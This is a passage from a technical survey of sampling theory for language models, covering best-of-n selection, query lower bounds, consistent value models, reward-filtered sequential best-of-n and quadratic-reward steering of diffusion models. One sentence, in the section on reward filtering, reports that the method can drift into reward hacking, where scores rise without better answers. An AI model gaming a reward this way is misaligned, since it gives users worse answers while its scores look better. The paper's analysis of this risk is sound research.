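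The table favours InferenceTimePessimism in one respect, because Huang and colleagues report its results at the best β but fix N for best-of-n. They say the two methods perform similarly when N is well tuned, which agrees with their theory because these tasks have right and wrong answers. A smaller test on 128 AlpacaEval questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, was too noisy to show which method was better. All the experiments used base models with about 7 billion parameters or fewer.

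### Choosing N

With an exact reward, such as a reliable test suite, more draws never lower the average reward of best-of-n. If one answer in ten is right, 44 draws include a right answer 99% of the time. If variety matters too, soft best-of-n or rejection sampling is better, because a larger n pushes best-of-n towards the few highest-scoring answers.

With an approximate reward, we can balance the two sources of loss. Suppose again that one answer in ten is right, with true reward 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, and that r̂ is never negative. The regret compared with always being right is then at most

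0.9^N + √N·ε_RM + √10·ε_RM

The three terms account for a pool with no right answer, the reward model's error on the answer that best-of-n returns, and its error on a right answer that best-of-n could have returned. When the reward model's error ε_RM is 0.01, the bound is lowest at about 50 draws, where it is 0.11. It rises to 0.35 at 1,000 draws and exceeds 1 at 10,000. When ε_RM is 0.05, the bound is lowest at about 30 draws, where it is 0.47.

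In practice, users don't know the success rate or ε_RM for a new prompt, and both vary between prompts. Measuring true accuracy at several values of N on a set of test prompts can show where best-of-n's average accuracy starts to decline. That N may still be too small for a hard prompt and too large for one on which r̂ is unreliable. InferenceTimePessimism needs similar tuning for β, but users can then make N as large as their compute allows.

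For some prompts, no choice of N gives a useful guarantee. If the base model is right once in 10,000 answers and ε_RM is 0.01, best-of-n needs about 10,000 draws to find a right answer, and at that N the error term is 1. Changing the selection method would not fix this, because the lower bound for all methods at that coverage and error is 0.25. A better guarantee requires a more accurate reward model or a base model that is right more often.

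## Which extra assumptions let a sampler need fewer calls?

The lower bounds on calls come from families of problems that a sampler cannot distinguish without making many calls. Extra assumptions about the target, the value model, the base model or the reward can sometimes rule out such a family and let a sampler finish with fewer calls.

### A target from a known class

The near-quadratic bound for constant-factor errors assumes that the target could be almost any distribution. In the same paper, Golowich and colleagues instead give the sampler a list F of distributions that includes the target. The sampler can compute any probability under the listed distributions without making a query, so only requests for estimates of the target's prefix probabilities count. As before, these estimates are exact for complete answers and within a factor R for partial ones. For a fixed R and a fixed number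 of possible next steps, about T·√(log|F|) queries are enough, where |F| is the number of distributions in the list.

A simpler algorithm shows how the list helps. Let p̂(s) be the estimate for a prefix s, and let p̄(s) be the average probability of s over the distributions still on the list. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw an answer from p̄ one step at a time.
2. Before each step, query p̂ for every possible next prefix. If p̂ is at least 2R times p̄ for one of them, stop.
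3. Remove every distribution that gives this prefix a probability below p̂/R, and start again with the shorter list.

The algorithm never removes the target, because the target's probability is always at least p̂/R. But it removes at least half of the other candidates each time. Suppose R = 2, the listed distributions give a prefix an average probability of 0.1, and the estimate is 0.4. The target then gives the prefix a probability of at least 0.2, twice the average. By Markov's inequality, at most half of the listed distributions can give it a probability that high.

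After at most log₂|F| halvings, either only the target remains or the runs rarely stop early. In the second case, rejection sampling can correct the finished answers, because none has a target probability more than 2R times its average probability. If a run stops early with probability ε, the answers the sampler loses have a total target probability of at most 2R²ε. Confirming that early stops are this rare takes about 1/ε runs after each halving, or about T·log|F|/ε queries in total.

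### Where the square root comes from

The full algorithm keeps its pool of partial answers after a halving. It repeatedly replaces one partial answer w in the pool with a random number of extensions, drawn from the average of the remaining distributions. It sets the chances of keeping and copying extensions so that each possible extension w′ appears p̂(w′)/p̂(w) times on average. At the end, the expected number of copies of each complete answer is proportional to its target probability.

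Picking a random answer from the final pool would still favour answers that tend to appear in small pools. The algorithm corrects this with a final rejection step, which works well only if the pool rarely grows beyond a fixed limit. To bound the pool's size, Golowich and colleagues sum the ratio of true to estimated prefix probability over all the answers in the pool. This sum is a martingale, so its expected value after the next replacement equals its current value. Every ratio is 1 for complete answers, so the final sum equals the pool's size.

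Each replacement halves the list, so at most log₂|F| are needed. Their random effects on the sum partly cancel, so the sum typically moves by only about √(log|F|) in total. A pool that starts with about that many partial answers therefore stays close to its original size, and extending each to a complete answer takes about T steps. The algorithm also drops most partial answers whose estimates fall far below the average, since the final step would almost certainly reject them. Otherwise, querying them could raise the total number of queries back to about T·log|F|.

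The next table gives the bounds for T = 1,000, without constants, factors of R, or the logarithmic factors in the upper bound.

| Size of the class | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,600 | 1,000 |
| e^10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| e^(T²) | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| e^(T⁴) | 1,000,000 | 21,000 |

In the last row, the upper bound comes from methods that ignore the class. The bounds are furthest apart at e^(T²), where known algorithms need about T² queries but the lower bound is about T.

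For large classes, the lower bound is √(log|F|) up to logarithmic factors. To prove it, Golowich and colleagues use the hard targets from their near-quadratic bound at a shorter length, about (log|F|)^(1/4), and pad the answers with zeros. The shorter length keeps the number of targets below |F|, but it also makes the targets easier to sample from.

A different argument applies to small classes of targets. Suppose a target returns 1,000 ones half the time, and otherwise returns i ones followed by zeros, for an unknown i below 1,000. With exact prefix probabilities, binary search finds i in about ten queries, because a string of ones has probability 1 up to length i and 1/2 beyond it. But an oracle that is wrong by a factor of 2 can return 1/2 for every string of ones, so the sampler must test the possible values of i one at a time. Coming within 1/16 of the target then takes more than 400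 queries.

### A model of test-time training

Golowich and colleagues interpret the known class as a model of test-time training, in which a system updates a language model's weights while working on a problem, using the model's partial answers and their rewards. AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, used reinforcement learning in this way.

In this interpretation, F contains the distributions that the model could represent after an update. The average over F represents the current model, and removing distributions that contradict the oracle represents an update. Updating the weights can help because feedback on one partial answer also changes the model's predictions for others.

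The algorithm is impractical because it must go through every distribution in F to compute its averages. A model with 100,000 16-bit weights has 2^1,600,000 possible settings. Even if a computer could list them all, T·√(log|F|) would be smaller than T² only for answers longer than about 1,050 steps. With seven billion weights, the answers would have to be longer than about 280,000 steps.

The full bound also grows in proportion to the number of possible next steps and contains a factor of R^12, which is 4,096 at R = 2. It assumes that F contains the target exactly, but a real model may be unable to represent the target whatever its weights.

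### Consistent value models

The near-quadratic bound holds even if the score of a partial answer differs from the average score one step later. A value model V̂ is consistent if the two are always equal, which makes V̂ the exact value function for some tilt weight τ̂. The near-quadratic bound also assumes that V̂ is exact on complete answers, but consistency does not require this because τ̂ may differ from the intended weight τ.

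If V̂ is consistent, the only error in step-by-step reweighting is the distance between the distribution that τ̂ defines and the target. When τ̂ is within a factor R of τ on every complete answer, Cohen and Fausti's bound limits the total variation distance to (R − 1)/(R + 1). For a 10% error (R = 1.1), the bound is 0.048, however long the answer is. In the earlier example with a's and b's, V̂ was not consistent, and the same 10% error produced a distance that grew with the length of the answer.

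Without assuming that the value model is consistent, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance is at most T·√(2·log R), plus a small term for imperfect sampling at each step. At T = 400, this bound falls below 0.1 only if V̂ is accurate to about three parts in 100 million.

If the sampler can also look up τ, it can remove the remaining error by accepting each finished answer y with probability proportional to τ(y)/τ̂(y). This ratio lies between 1/R and R, so the sampler needs at most R² finished answers on average. For a fixed R, the number of calls therefore grows like T instead of T².

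In the two-step example, suppose V̂ is the exact value function for weights 3, 1, 1 and 1, where 11 has weight 3 instead of its true weight of 5. Step-by-step reweighting then returns 11 half the time. If the sampler always accepts 11 and accepts each other answer with probability 3/5, the probability of 11 becomes 0.5/0.8 = 5/8, which matches the target. On average, the sampler generates 1.25 complete answers for each one it accepts.

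One way to guarantee consistency is to train a second language model, π₁, and define V̂(s) as π₁(s)/π_ref(s), because the average of this ratio over the base model's next steps equals the ratio at s. However, step-by-step reweighting with this V̂ samples from π₁, so learning an accurate V̂ means learning a language model close to the target. Rohatgi and colleagues note that value models with built-in consistency may be harder to learn, while a value model fitted directly to the weights of sampled completions need not be consistent.

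### Showing the model its best answers

The lower bounds for drawing complete answers assume that every draw uses the same prompt. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (Yu, Di and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption by adding earlier answers to the prompt, which changes what the model writes next. Its method, reward-filtered sequential best-of-n, adds an answer only if its reward is at least a threshold γ. After N draws, it returns the answer with the highest reward.

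They analyse a language model that is a mixture of sources, such as different styles of writing in its training data. Each training record contains a prompt and several answers from one source. A model that has learned this pattern perfectly can infer the source from the answers in its prompt. After answers a₁, …, a_m, it gives source k a weight proportional to

p_k · π_k(a₁) · … · π_k(a_m)

where p_k is the source's share of the training data and π_k(a) is the probability that the source writes answer a.

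Suppose 1% of the data comes from an expert source. The expert writes the single best answer, which has reward 1, in 1% of cases and good answers, which have reward 0.9, in 40%. Both kinds of answer are 100 times rarer in the rest of the data. With the original prompt, the model writes the best answer about once in 5,000 draws, but it takes only about 120 draws on average to write an answer with reward 0.9 or more. Adding that answer to the prompt raises the expert's weight from 1% to 50%, and adding a second such answer raises it to 99%. The model then writes the best answer nearly 1% of the time, so the whole search takes about 220 draws on average.

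The model always mixes its sources, so no choice of earlier answers can raise the probability of the best answer above the expert's 1%. Yu and colleagues use this limit to prove a general lower bound. They also claim that this bound is strictly lower than the fixed-prompt bound whenever the sources differ, but this holds only if they differ in how often they write the best answer.

Their guarantee covers a version that uses the original prompt until it has collected m answers above the threshold. Let N₀ be the number of draws needed with the original prompt, N₁ the number needed from the best source, and N_c the number needed to collect the m answers. If N₀ is greater than N_c, the method needs about

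N₁ + √(N_c·(N₀ − N₁))

draws, up to logarithmic factors. Otherwise, it does no better than ordinary best-of-n. In the example, with a permitted regret of 0.01, m is 2 and the formula gives about 1,200 draws, well above the 220 from the direct calculation. The method helps most when the best answer is rare but good answers from the same source are easier to find.

The guarantee assumes that every answer above the threshold is more likely, by at least a fixed factor, under the best source than under any other. If the reward model overrates answers from a worse source, adding them to the prompt makes the language model write more like them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback can lead to reward hacking, where the system gets high scores without giving better answers. They measure success by regret, so the theorem does not guarantee that the output is close to the original reward-tilted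 distribution.

The experiments compared reward filtering with ordinary best-of-n and with a version that adds earlier answers regardless of reward. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-0.6B-Thinking on the MATH500, AMC and AIME mathematics problems and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. Reward filtering was consistently more accurate than best-of-n for both models. With more draws, its advantage persisted or grew on MATH500 and AIME 2024, but the other methods gradually caught up on GPQA-Diamond, AMC 2023 and AIME 2025.

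In further tests on MATH500 with the larger Qwen model, thresholds of 0.93, 0.95 and 0.97 worked about equally well, while 0.90 and 0.99 reduced accuracy. Keeping the three highest-scoring answers instead of using a threshold was also less accurate, especially with few draws, probably because even the top three may be wrong on hard problems. With a reward model that scored only complete answers, filtering still beat the alternatives, but accuracy fell slightly at large budgets. The experiments left out the initial collection stage, so they do not test the exact algorithm in the main theorem. Fewer draws may not shorten the wait, because the method cannot run all its draws in parallel.

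### Quadratic rewards for diffusion models

The hidden-string bounds allow the reward to be any function of the answer. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, instead assume that the reward follows a simple formula. They study diffusion models, which generate data such as images by starting with random noise and gradually removing it. If x is a vector of d numbers and p(x) is its density under the base model, the target is proportional to p(x)·exp(r(x)), where

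r(x) = xᵀAx + bᵀx

for a matrix A and a vector b. The sampler can query the exact score function, which here means the gradient of the log density after adding any chosen amount of noise. This function tells a diffusion model how to remove the noise.

If A is zero, the reward is linear and sampling is efficient. The score function of the tilted distribution is the original score function at a shifted point, plus a constant vector, so computing it takes one query to the original. The earlier target with 100 random bits and a reward for each 1 has a linear reward. With the score function, the computation needed to sample from such targets grows only polynomially with the number of bits and the required accuracy, instead of exponentially as in exact rejection sampling.

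A single negative quadratic term can make sampling intractable. Suppose the base model chooses each entry of x to be 1 or −1 at random, and the reward is −(d + 5)·(wᵀx)² for a list w of d whole numbers. An x with wᵀx = 0 splits the list into two groups with equal sums, and deciding whether such a split exists is an NP-hard problem called PARTITION. Each split has tilt weight 1, while every other x has weight at most e^(−d−5). There are only 2^d vectors, so if a split exists, a sample from the target is one with probability at least 200/201. An efficient sampler would therefore give an efficient randomised algorithm for PARTITION, and so for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists doubt is possible.

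The matrix in this example has rank one, so the reward depends on x only through the single number wᵀx. The score function of the base model is easy to compute, so the difficulty does not come from a lack of information. However, hard cases of PARTITION involve very large numbers, so the theorem does not rule out an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the magnitude of the entries in A. Moitra and colleagues think such an algorithm is unlikely to exist.

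Positive quadratic rewards of low rank are tractable. If r(x) = ½‖Lx‖² for a matrix L with k rows, a formula called the Hubbard–Stratonovich transform gives

exp(½‖Lx‖²) = E_z[exp(zᵀLx)]

where z contains k independent standard normal numbers. The right-hand side is an average of linear tilts, so the sampler can first choose z with the right probability and then sample from the corresponding linear tilt. To choose z, it estimates the average tilt weight at each point of a grid. The number of grid points grows exponentially with k, but for a fixed k the total time is polynomial in d, the required accuracy and the sizes of x and L.

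Moitra and colleagues explain why a simpler method, which alternates between sampling x and z, can fail. If the base model has two well-separated clusters, a positive z makes one cluster more likely, and samples from that cluster make another positive z more likely. The method can then stay in one cluster for a very long time, whereas the grid lets the sampler weigh both clusters directly.

This kind of guarantee requires low rank. For positive quadratic rewards of any rank, Moitra and colleagues show that an efficient sampler could solve MAX-CUT, another NP-hard problem, in which the task is to divide a network into two parts with as many links between them as possible. This holds even if the sampler's running time may grow polynomially with the size of A. The efficient algorithms guarantee a small Wasserstein distance, which measures how far samples must move to turn one distribution into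 the other, but this does not imply a small total variation distance.
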